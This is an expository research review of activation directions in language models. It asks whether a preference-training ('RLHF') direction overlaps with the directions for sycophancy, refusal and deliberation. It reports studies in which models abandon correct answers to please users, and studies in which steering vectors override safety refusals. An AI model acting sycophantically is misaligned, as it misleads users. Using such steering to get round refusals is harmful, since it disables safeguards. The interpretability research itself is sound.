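# The RLHF direction in language models and its overlap with sycophancy, refusal and deliberation

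## Activation directions and preference training

Large language models turn text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and compute each next word from them. Researchers have found that some of a model's behaviours correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of these numbers. Activations tend to lie further along one direction when the model is about to refuse a request, and further along another when it is about to side with a mistaken user, a form of sycophancy. Most chat models are also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the responses people prefer. "The RLHF direction" is a loose name for a direction meant to capture what this training changed or what it rewards. Researchers have constructed it in several ways, and the results may differ. If it overlaps with the directions for sycophancy, refusal or deliberation (reasoning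 in writing before answering), training a model to give preferred responses could change those behaviours as a side effect.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to a token's vector from that vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. The vector being updated is called the residual stream. Its value depends on the layer and the token position, so an activation must be specified by both. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into a probability for every token that could come next. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied Meta's Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32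 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each token position.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that properties correspond to directions in this space, where a direction is a vector of length one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares these directions to sliders. Each input sets thousands of sliders, one per direction, and their combined positions determine the activation.

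*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version fails because some features have other shapes. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the counterexample. Lee and colleagues would rather researchers specify the model, layer, property and test data for every claim. The choice of property matters. Nanda and colleagues used a simple linear classifier to read the colour of each stone from the activations of a model trained on the board game Othello. Its accuracy was 62–75% when the labels were black and white, and 99% when they were "mine" and "yours". The layer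 matters too. Lee and colleagues report that Agarwal and colleagues got their best results for a set of behaviours that included sycophancy and refusal at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model. Nobody has yet explained why the middle layers work so well.

### From two sets of examples to a direction

The commonest recipe for a behaviour direction is the difference of means. Run the model on examples that show the behaviour and on contrasting examples that do not, record the activations at the same layer and a comparable token position, average each set, and subtract:

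$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{with}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without}}$$

Dividing *v* by its length gives the direction. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, and two sycophantic responses gave the activations (5, 5) and (7, 3), while two honest ones gave (2, 1) and (4, −1). The averages are (6, 4) and (3, 0). Their difference, *v*, is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8).

An activation's projection measures how far the activation lies along this direction. It is a single number, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.

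| Response | Activation | Projection onto (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| Sycophantic | (7, 3) | 6.6 |
| Honest | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Honest | (4, −1) | 1.6 |

Anything that differs between the two sets ends up in the direction, whether or not it has to do with the behaviour. If the sycophantic responses were also longer, the direction would partly track length. Braun limits this by using each question twice, once followed by the answer letter that matches the behaviour and once by the other letter, and recording the activation at that letter, so the question's topic largely cancels out. The usual method for refusal controls less for such differences. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024) compares harmful and harmless instructions, using the activation at the last token before the response, and cautions that the resulting direction may represent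 "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

One behaviour can also yield several directions. Braun compared seven ways of wording the training prompts for the same behaviours. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, so what is called "the sycophancy direction" of a model may be only one of several.

Researchers can also get a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts the property from the activation. The learned weights are the direction. While the difference of means only connects two averages, training a probe adjusts the weights to separate the examples as well as possible, so the probe will use any cue that helps.

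Once a direction is in hand, there are two standard ways to intervene with it. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs. Adding five times the toy direction to the honest activation (4, −1) moves it to (7, 3), exactly where one of the sycophantic responses lay. Projecting out removes the component along the direction:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot d)\,d$$

For the sycophantic activation (5, 5), whose projection is 7, this leaves (0.8, −0.6), with a projection of zero. The honest responses in the example had an average projection of 1.8, so projecting out takes the activation below the normal level. The same operation works on any vector, including another direction, and researchers use it to find what remains of one behaviour direction after removing the component that lies along another.

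### Reading a property and changing a behaviour

A probe may predict a behaviour almost perfectly using information that the model itself does not use. Lee and colleagues distinguish between the claim that a property has become readable from the activations and the claim that the later layers use it to produce the output. Testing the second claim requires an intervention.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran such a test on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a learned set of 16,384. They told the model to answer factual questions falsely and used a probe to detect truth from its activations. Then they ranked the SAE features twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how strongly it affected the model's choice between "True"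 and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features shared by the two lists flipped the model's answer in up to 27% of cases. Removing equally large sets found only on the probe list flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features did change the probe's output, and by more than removing the shared ones did.

This result comes from one model on one narrow task, and the flips went overwhelmingly from "True" to "False", so removing the features did not make the model honest. But other work also finds a gap between what a probe can detect and what steering can change. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, the probe's confidence on a given case was uncorrelated with how much steering changed the answer (a correlation of −0.002). The paper also cites the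 reverse case, in which steering worked although no probe could detect the property.

As Braun recounts, Tan and colleagues found that a steering vector that works on average can have no effect on many inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others, and strong steering degrades the text. In Braun's tests on 36 sets of questions, steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of examples were well separated along the steering direction.

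### How a base model becomes a chat model

Pretraining comes first and teaches the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. This produces the base model, which continues text and may respond to a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example responses. Preference training comes next and uses judgements about which of two responses is better. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the checkpoints from every stage of their models, so researchers can see what each stage did. However, the team deliberately mixed instructions and reasoning traces into the later part of the base model's training, so even the base model's behaviour may partly reflect that kind of data.

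Classic RLHF has two steps. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score *r* such that the gap between two scores predicts which one people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Left alone, this would push the model towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate, so there is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, writes the objective as

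$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, π the model in training and π_ref the starting model, usually the SFT checkpoint. The KL term measures how much more probable the new model makes its own responses than the starting model would, on a logarithmic scale. The best possible solution has a simple form:

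$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's score, then rescales by *Z* so that the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model assigns two responses equal probability and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1.

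Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same formula and solves it for the reward, which *Value Drifts* (2025) gives as

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term *Z* depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. The language model's probabilities are enough to compute what remains, so DPO needs no separate reward model. It trains the model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas RLHF scores fresh responses from the model as it changes, so the two methods can produce different models.

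Preference training no longer requires human feedback. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how Olmo 3's Instruct model was trained with DPO on about 260,000 pairs. In nearly half of them, the chosen response came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model of the same family, with no judge. GPT-4.1 judged most of the remaining pairs.

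Current models then go through another round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where a program that verifies the result replaces the reward model. Lambert notes that many recent recipes for this stage drop the penalty for drift. The difference between a base model and the chat model built on it therefore reflects SFT, preference training and the training on checkable tasks, rather than RLHF alone. It can also include other training. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct, a model meant to answer directly, began from a checkpoint that had already learned to write out its reasoning. Isolating the effect of preference training requires comparing the checkpoints just before and just after it.

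### Sycophancy, refusal and deliberation

Sycophancy is the tendency to favour pleasing the user over being accurate, through excessive praise or agreement with a false belief. For example, a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, but when the user replies "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", it apologises and says Sydney. Blank and colleagues measured how often models abandon a correct answer after such pushback. For Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO and stayed there through the final round of reinforcement learning. In the official checkpoints of Tülu 3, another open model, it fell slightly after DPO. The effect of preference training on sycophancy therefore differs between models, even when one isolates that stage.

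Refusal means declining a user's request, usually because it looks harmful. For example, a chat model might answer "How can I make a bomb?" with "Sorry, I cannot help you."

Deliberation means writing out intermediate steps before answering. A deliberating model asked for 17 × 24 first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then adds them, and may check the sum before answering 408. A model that does not deliberate gives 408 immediately. Ettinger and colleagues trained the Think version of Olmo 3 to write out such steps and the Instruct version to answer without them.

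There is some reason to think of training as movement along directions. Fine-tuning seems to build little new machinery and instead to "nudge" activations towards regions that produce the desired behaviour, as *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* suggests in a footnote. Such a nudge rarely affects only one behaviour. In the toy example, suppose a second behaviour has the direction (1, 0). Moving five units along the sycophancy direction then raises the projection onto that direction by three, even though the second behaviour was not the target. Real models show similar spillover. Braun cites work by Zou and colleagues in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. This raises the question of which other behaviours change if preference training moves a model along one direction.

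## What "the RLHF direction" can refer to

Researchers have built RLHF directions in four main ways. They compare a model's activations before and after training, compare the responses people preferred with the ones they rejected, train a vector that makes preferred responses more likely, or look for the direction along which a reward score rises. A fifth candidate, the Assistant Axis, separates a chat model's default character from the other roles it can play. Each could reasonably be called "the RLHF direction", but the directions can be completely different, even for the same model and data.

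Suppose again that the residual stream holds only two numbers, and that someone records the activations for one preferred and one rejected response, before and after preference training:

| Response | SFT checkpoint | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | (2, 4) | (5, 4) |
| Rejected | (2, 1) | (5, 1) |

Training moved both activations by (3, 0), so the direction of change is (1, 0). The preferred response differs from the rejected one by (0, 3) in both checkpoints, which gives a perpendicular direction, (0, 1). A sycophancy direction of (1, 0) would have a cosine similarity of 1 with the first "RLHF direction" and 0 with the second.

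### Comparing a model before and after training

The most literal construction averages how far training moved the activations on a set of texts:

$$v_{\text{shift}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_{\text{before}}(x_i)\right]$$

Here *h* is the activation at a chosen layer and token position when the model reads the text *x*. Computing this training shift requires two checkpoints and some text, but no preference data. The later checkpoint must have started from the earlier one's weights, because otherwise the two residual streams may not share axes and the difference between their activations means little.

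The training shift reflects all the training between the two checkpoints. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, took the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on code with security flaws, subtracted those of its base model, and called the result the "alignment direction". Giordani describes the Instruct model as aligned through SFT, so there is no basis for attributing this direction to preference training. It also isn't a residual-stream direction in the usual sense, because Giordani joined the 5,120 activation values at each of the first 64 response tokens into one vector of 327,680 values. The direction did track a real change. After further training on insecure code made the Instruct model misbehave, its activations still resembled those of the original Instruct model in the early layers but drifted back towards the base model's in the deeper ones.

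The base-to-chat shift also depends on the text used to measure it. Base models have seen little of the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested six base models on multiple-choice questions and found that four could barely answer correctly in chat format, though they could read plain text. A shift measured on chat-formatted text therefore probably reflects, in part, the model learning to read the format, which has little to do with preferences.

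### Comparing preferred and rejected responses

The second construction is a difference of means, with people's verdicts as the labels:

$$v_{\text{pref}} = \bar{h}_{\text{preferred}} - \bar{h}_{\text{rejected}}$$

This direction requires pairs of responses and a single model, which may have had no preference training. It captures how that model represents the responses people like, whether or not training changed anything.

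*Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) uses such a vector instead of preference training. Its method, PaLRS, starts from 100 pairs of preferred and rejected answers to maths or programming questions. It computes the difference at several template tokens and at every layer from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. It keeps the candidate with the largest component along the average activation of the preferred answers, then rescales it to the length of that average. As the model generates a response, PaLRS adds a multiple of this vector to each token's activation at the chosen layer.

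They tried this on five models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The maths vector raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by about 14% on average over the unsteered models. The programming vector raised scores on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, by about 22%. Scores on five general benchmarks changed little for most of the models. The steered models matched or beat versions trained with DPO or SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO, even though some of those versions were trained on 10,000 pairs. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PaLRS took about 25 seconds and DPO took 2,444 seconds.

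These gains probably overstate the effect somewhat, because they come from the best settings found in a search, and pushing too hard along the direction made every model worse. Still, the direction clearly has an effect. The largest gain was 53%, for Mistral 7B on HumanEval, where the score rose from 0.15 to 0.23. La Cava and Tagarelli list SFT as that model's only post-training, so preference training cannot have created the direction in it.

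The vector is a difference of means, so it includes whatever tends to accompany preferred responses. A vector built from Olmo 3's pairs of large-model and small-model responses, for instance, would include every consistent difference in style between the two models. Preference in the PaLRS data largely meant correctness, so a vector built from that data may have little in common with one built from pairs about tone or safety.

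### Training a vector on preference pairs

Averaging only describes activations. One can also search directly for a vector that has the desired effect. Bidirectional preference optimisation (BiPO), which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps all the model's weights fixed and trains a single vector *v*, added at one layer, with a variant of the DPO loss. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used it to make a model's responses more or less relationship-seeking. The objective is to find the *v* that minimises

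$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(d\beta\log\frac{\pi(r_T\mid A(q)+dv)}{\pi(r_T\mid A(q))} - d\beta\log\frac{\pi(r_O\mid A(q)+dv)}{\pi(r_O\mid A(q))}\right)\right]$$

where *A(q)* stands for the activations that the question *q* produces at the chosen layer, π for the rest of the model, and *r_T* and *r_O* for the target response and its opposite. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the steered model may depart from the original. The number *d* is +1 or −1 at random. When it is +1, the loss falls if adding *v* makes the target response more likely relative to its opposite. When it is −1, the loss falls if subtracting *v* does the reverse. The result is a vector that works in both directions.

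Like PaLRS, BiPO needs preference pairs, but it also needs training through the model's later layers. The vector it finds depends on the pairs. Pairs built on relationship-seeking responses give a relationship-seeking vector, and only pairs like those in a model's actual preference training would give an RLHF direction. *YaPO* (2026) objects that BiPO's vectors suffer from "dense entanglement", where one vector mixes many features, and instead trains a combination of a few SAE features.

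Another problem is that many different vectors can have almost the same effect. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained one constant vector per layer for each of nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or persona, in 18 models. The trained vectors kept at least 90% of their effect when rotated by up to 34° (a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the original) and half when rotated by up to 50° (0.64). The target behaviours were not human preferences, but if vectors trained on preferences tolerate similar rotations, a cosine of 0.64 between two RLHF directions would not show that they have different effects.

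Trained vectors were also much more effective than those found by averaging. Gröger and colleagues scored vectors on a scale where 1 means the model always shows the behaviour. Their trained vectors scored 0.68, while the best of three extraction methods, one of which was the difference of means, scored 0.17. So if a difference-of-means vector fails to change a behaviour, that is weak evidence that no direction would.

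### Looking for the reward

A reward model has a direction of this kind built in. Developers usually make one by replacing a language model's final matrix with a single vector *w*, so that the score is

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Moving *h* along *w* raises the score more than moving it the same distance in any other direction. But *w* belongs to the last layer of the reward model, which is a separate network from the chat model and may use different axes. *w* also reflects the reward model's errors, such as scoring long responses too highly, and some researchers remove directions for these biases.

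The alternative is to look for the reward in the chat model itself, by training a probe to predict texts' reward scores from the model's activations. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained probes on sparse features of preference-trained models to estimate the feedback that a text would have earned. They then compared the estimates with the real feedback to judge how accurately the model had learned it. This approach has a heavier data requirement because someone must supply the scores. Like any probe, this one may also pick up anything that correlates with reward.

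Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a reward-like direction in Qwen3-8B without using a reward model or preference data. They generated 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a metaphor", and the user replies only +1 or −1. They took the first paragraph written after the assistant had worked out the rule, averaged the activations before and after the words that satisfied it, and subtracted the "before" average from the "after" average. The resulting "value axis" almost perfectly separated tokens before those words from tokens after them on 25 held-out rules.

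To test whether preference training affects this axis, they then used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to prefer one arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". The preferred word had the highest projection among the options in 21% of trials before training, close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. When they placed the words in ordinary sentences, the projection rose about 25 times as much for the preferred word as for others. DPO can evidently move activations along a direction for some content while hardly moving them for other content.

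### The model's own preferences

A direction for what the model itself prefers is distinct from all of these. Language models consistently pick some tasks over others, and Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a "preference vector" behind those choices. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, recorded which one each model completed, and gave the tasks scores that best explained the choices. They trained a probe to predict these scores from activations at the end of the task prompt. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

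The direction also controls which task the model chooses, at least in Gemma. Adding it to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's moved the probability of choosing the first task between about 1% and about 99%, depending on the sign. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

What the vector encodes depends on the character the model is playing. By default, harmless tasks had higher projections onto it than harmful ones. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, the order reversed. The order did not reverse for a probe on a separate text encoder, which represents only the content of the conversation. Human raters' judgements would not reverse either, so this vector and an RLHF direction are different objects, even if preference training helped to shape both. Gilg and colleagues also report that steering along their vector can override refusals.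 This is evidence of a causal link between refusal and the model's task preferences, but it does not show how either relates to an RLHF direction.

### Does preference training add a single vector?

If preference training moved every activation by the same amount, most of the disagreement about how to compute the training shift would disappear, because any text would give the same answer. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO does almost exactly this, and that it teaches a model "how to behave, not what to believe".

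Their argument begins with how a model turns its last activation into probabilities. Let *h* be the vector that the final matrix multiplies. The matrix holds an output vector *e* for every token, and a token's score, or logit, is the product of *h* with its output vector. The log-probability of token *k* is

$$\log \pi(k) = h\cdot e_k - \log\sum_j \exp(h\cdot e_j)$$

The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when one subtracts the log-probability of a rejected token from that of a preferred one:

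$$\log \pi(y^+) - \log \pi(y^-) = h\cdot(e_{y^+} - e_{y^-})$$

The right-hand side is linear in *h*, so its gradient is just the difference of the output vectors:

$$\nabla_h\left[\log \pi(y^+) - \log \pi(y^-)\right] = e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$$

If the output vectors are (1, 2) for the preferred token and (1, −1) for the rejected one, the difference is (0, 3). Moving *h* by (0, 1) widens the logit gap by 3, which multiplies the ratio of the preferred token's probability to the rejected token's by about 20. Moving *h* by (1, 0) leaves the gap unchanged. For a single pair of tokens, the push from the DPO loss always points along this difference, and only its size changes, shrinking as the model gets the pair right.

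To test the idea, Raina and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B with DPO on two public preference datasets and recorded its final-layer activations on new prompts before and after training. The cosine similarity between each prompt's change and the average change clustered between 0.92 and 0.96. They also computed the singular values of the matrix of changes, which measure how strongly the changes extend along a series of perpendicular directions. The second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first. From about the 22nd layer up, almost all of the change lay along one direction. When they subtracted the average change from the DPO model's activations, the model behaved almost as it had before DPO.

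However, D-STEER's algebra describes the difference between two tokens' output vectors, while its measured cosines use the average change in activations. D-STEER uses the same symbol for both vectors and gives no figure for how closely they agree.

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, point out that these directions need not agree because the token pair changes from example to example. One training pair may favour "Sorry" over "Sure", another "Canberra" over "Sydney", and each pulls the activation along its own difference. The pulls will have something in common if the data keep favouring similar tokens, such as polite openings, but that depends on the dataset and the identity does not guarantee it. The identity is also exact only at the first token where the two responses diverge. After that, the model is processing two different texts, so there is no longer a single *h* to factor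 out. The objection supports the paper's own proposal, a steering method whose effect varies with context, but it holds regardless.

A constant vector is also limited in what it could do at the last layer, where much of the D-STEER evidence comes from. Adding *v* to *h* changes the score of token *k* by the same amount, *v · e_k*, for every prompt. This could make a model more polite across prompts, or make a model that already leaned towards refusing harmful requests actually refuse them, but it could not create the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. A constant vector added at an earlier layer can do more, because later layers combine it with what they have computed from the prompt, as Gröger and colleagues note about their own constant vectors.

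Even the high cosines are less impressive than they look. Gröger and colleagues measured the same statistic for models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that adds a small trainable update Δ*W* to each weight matrix. If *z* is the input to a matrix and μ is the average input, the update adds

$$\Delta W z = \Delta W \mu + \Delta W (z - \mu)$$

The term Δ*W*μ is the same for every input, so when inputs have a large average in common, almost any update moves them in similar directions. Across 17 tasks, the average cosine between the change for one input and the shared change was 0.91 for trained updates and 0.84 for updates with random weights. Raina and colleagues report no such baseline, so it is hard to know how much of their 0.92–0.96 reflects DPO. Comparing separate training runs is more informative. The shared change from LoRA had a cosine of 0.64 with the constant vectors that Gröger and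 colleagues trained independently for the same tasks, compared with 0.06 for random weights. Training therefore does find a shared direction for these tasks, but they were mostly question-answering benchmarks, not preference training.

Whether the changes share a direction depends partly on which weights training alters. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) treats fine-tuning and steering in one framework. Fine-tuning changes the weights by a constant amount, but the resulting change in activations can depend on the input. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* works out when this happens in a simplified transformer with linear attention. A rank-one update has the form *b*(*a · z*), so its output always lies along *b* and varies only in amount. If the update applies to the value and output matrices, which write information into the residual stream, every activation shifts along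 one fixed line, whatever the data. If it applies to the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each token attends to the others, the direction of the shift depends on the context. When all the matrices were trainable, both kinds of change mattered and interacted.

Preference training usually updates all of these matrices, and not with rank-one changes, so the theorem does not guarantee a single direction. Changes in attention also appear to matter in practice. Gupta and colleagues took a model after DPO and the same model after its final round of reinforcement learning, and ran each version with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. This moved each version's susceptibility to a wrong answer suggested by the user 61–73% of the way to the other's level. They found this in both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, although the training stage they studied came after preference training.

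Other work finds several components in the change. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training), once with SFT and once with DPO. For each layer, they fitted a map *Wx + b* from the activations before training to those after it. They then counted how many perpendicular components of *W − I*, where *I* is the identity matrix, they needed to account for a given share of the change. With SFT, the number was one in the first ten layers, peaked around the 20th and returned to one at the last. With DPO, it was still rising at the last layer, where D-STEER finds the change concentrated almost entirely in one direction.

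These two results are more compatible than they seem. If DPO added the same vector to every activation, the fit would assign that vector to *b* and leave *W − I* at zero. The components that Pan and colleagues counted therefore describe how the change varies between inputs. Raina and colleagues left the average change in their matrix, where it dominates. Their cosines imply that 8% to 15% of each change's squared length lies in other directions.

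A remainder of that size can matter for behaviour. In the tasks that Gröger and colleagues studied, the shared part accounted for 83% of the squared length of the changes. Keeping only the shared part of the trained update preserved 85% of the improvement, but removing it still left 61%. For behaviours such as adopting a persona, removing the shared part left only about a third of the improvement.

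Giordani's comparison of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and its Instruct version also counts against a single vector. Giordani decomposed the differences between the two models' final-layer activations, once for insecure code and once for toxic text. The leading component for toxic text closely matched the second component for insecure code, whereas a constant shift should have produced the same leading component in both. Here too the training was mainly SFT, but the general picture is that post-training produces a substantial shared change and also input-dependent changes, which are lost when a direction is built by averaging.

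### Overlap with sycophancy, refusal and deliberation

Searches of arXiv in December 2026 found no study that extracts an RLHF direction and measures its overlap with sycophancy, refusal and deliberation together. Existing studies tend to cover one behaviour at a time, using different models and different ways of constructing the direction, so their results are not directly comparable.

For sycophancy, the nearest thing to a direct measurement comes from Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They extracted a sycophancy direction *d* from each of three open models (SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3) and projected the preferred and rejected responses in each model's preference data onto it. On average, the preferred responses had higher projections in all three. This gap is itself an overlap with the preferred-minus-rejected vector, since

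$$\bar{h}_{\text{preferred}}\cdot d - \bar{h}_{\text{rejected}}\cdot d = v_{\text{pref}}\cdot d$$

The cosine similarity between the two directions must therefore be positive in all three models. Its size is unknown, because calculating it would require dividing the gap by the length of *v*_pref.

Gupta and colleagues ran a causal test, but for SFT. They subtracted the activations of the Llama 3.1 8B base model from those of Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, which was trained from that base, at the position where the answer begins. They then added the resulting direction to the base model at layer 12. On 120 test prompts that suggested a wrong answer, the steered base model gave that answer 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the SFT model. Adding a random direction did not raise the rate. Steering also impaired the model, which answered 40% of questions correctly without a suggestion, compared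 with 79% for the SFT model. Some of its apparent sycophancy may therefore reflect a reduced ability to answer correctly.

Pan and colleagues found that, in the later layers, the largest component of the change from safety training predicted well whether the model would refuse. Yet all the components they found had a cosine similarity near zero with the usual refusal direction. These results are compatible because the components are patterns in the original activations that trigger a change, and the change itself can point in a different direction. Two perpendicular directions can also both predict the same behaviour if their projections are correlated across prompts.

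The only evidence on deliberation comes from the value axis. Jiang and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B along this axis while it solved competition maths problems. The model was less likely to backtrack with phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually" when steered towards high value, and more likely to when steered towards low value. Deliberation is therefore causally linked to a reward-like direction that DPO can influence. But they built the axis from feedback inside conversations, so the result doesn't show what a direction built from human preferences would do.

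## How two directions are compared, within a model and across model families

The overlap results so far mix three kinds of evidence. People call all of them "entanglement", but any one can be present without the others. Two directions are geometrically entangled if their cosine similarity is far from zero, statistically entangled if projections onto them rise and fall together across prompts, and causally entangled if steering along one changes the behaviour associated with the other.

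### Geometric, statistical and causal entanglement

For two directions *u* and *v* of length one, the cosine similarity is just *u · v*. Once the directions are fixed, the model's activations play no part in it. The statistical measure depends on them entirely. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations over some set of prompts, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. The covariance of the two projections is *u*ᵀΣ*v*, and dividing by their standard deviations gives the correlation:

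$$\text{corr}(u,v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma u)(v^\top \Sigma v)}}$$

Suppose the residual stream holds two numbers, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. Let the sycophancy direction be *u* = (1, 0) and the refusal direction be *v* = (0, 1). These directions are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0, but the projections onto them have a correlation of 0.8. Anyone plotting the two projections against each other would conclude that sycophancy and refusal are closely linked.

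Two directions can also overlap when their projections are uncorrelated. If *u* is still (1, 0), *v* is (0.6, 0.8), and the covariance between the two coordinates is −0.75, then the cosine is 0.6, but the covariance of the projections is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0.

Causal entanglement depends on what the later layers do with the activation. Suppose that, in the example with covariance 0.8, the model refuses exactly when the second number is positive. Adding any amount of (1, 0) doesn't change the second number, so steering along the sycophancy direction doesn't affect refusal, despite the correlation of 0.8. A good probe for refusal would give (0, 1). The difference of means would give a multiple of (0.8, 1), because prompts with a high second number also tend to have a high first number. The refusal direction's cosine with the sycophancy direction is therefore 0 with the probe and 0.62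 with the difference of means, even though the model and its refusals are the same.

Real directions show a gap of this kind. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a family of directions that runs from a probe to the difference of means:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ_W is the covariance within each class, *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a number the researcher chooses. When λ is small, the formula shrinks the components along which examples of the same class vary most, which makes the classes easier to tell apart. When λ is very large, only the direction of Δμ is left. The researchers tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property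 scores higher than a random one without it. The best probes reached 0.96–0.98, against 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. But directions closer to the difference of means worked better for steering. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did when both disrupted unrelated text equally.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared trained probes with differences of means in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes were better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations but worse at steering them. Sycophancy may be an exception, since the probes were worse at detecting it and better at steering it. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this partly to the data. So there is no general rule for choosing which sycophancy direction to compare, and a paper that reports a cosine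 has to say which kind of direction it used.

Unlike cosine similarity and correlation, causal entanglement need not be symmetric. Steering along the sycophancy direction could change refusal even if steering along the refusal direction does not change sycophancy, because later layers may use the two directions differently.

An inner product predicts causal effects in one case, when one of the vectors is the gradient of the other behaviour, meaning the direction in which that behaviour increases fastest. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) takes this approach for single words. Its vectors come from the model's Jacobian, which describes how the output responds to small changes in the activations, and their inner products predict how steering towards one word affects the others. A difference of means is not a gradient, so its cosines are not guaranteed to predict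 causal effects. A later section examines whether they predict causal transfer in practice.

### Why some researchers replace the ordinary inner product

Cosine similarity also depends on the coordinates. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Tripling the first number in every activation changes them to (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If the next set of weights divides the first number by three, the model still computes the same thing.

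At the last layer, nothing in the model's output settles which coordinates to use. As in the D-STEER algebra, only the products *h · e* of activations and output vectors matter, and these stay the same if one multiplies every output vector by an invertible matrix *A* and every activation by the transpose of its inverse:

$$(A^{-\top}h)\cdot(Ae) = h^\top A^{-1}A\,e = h\cdot e$$

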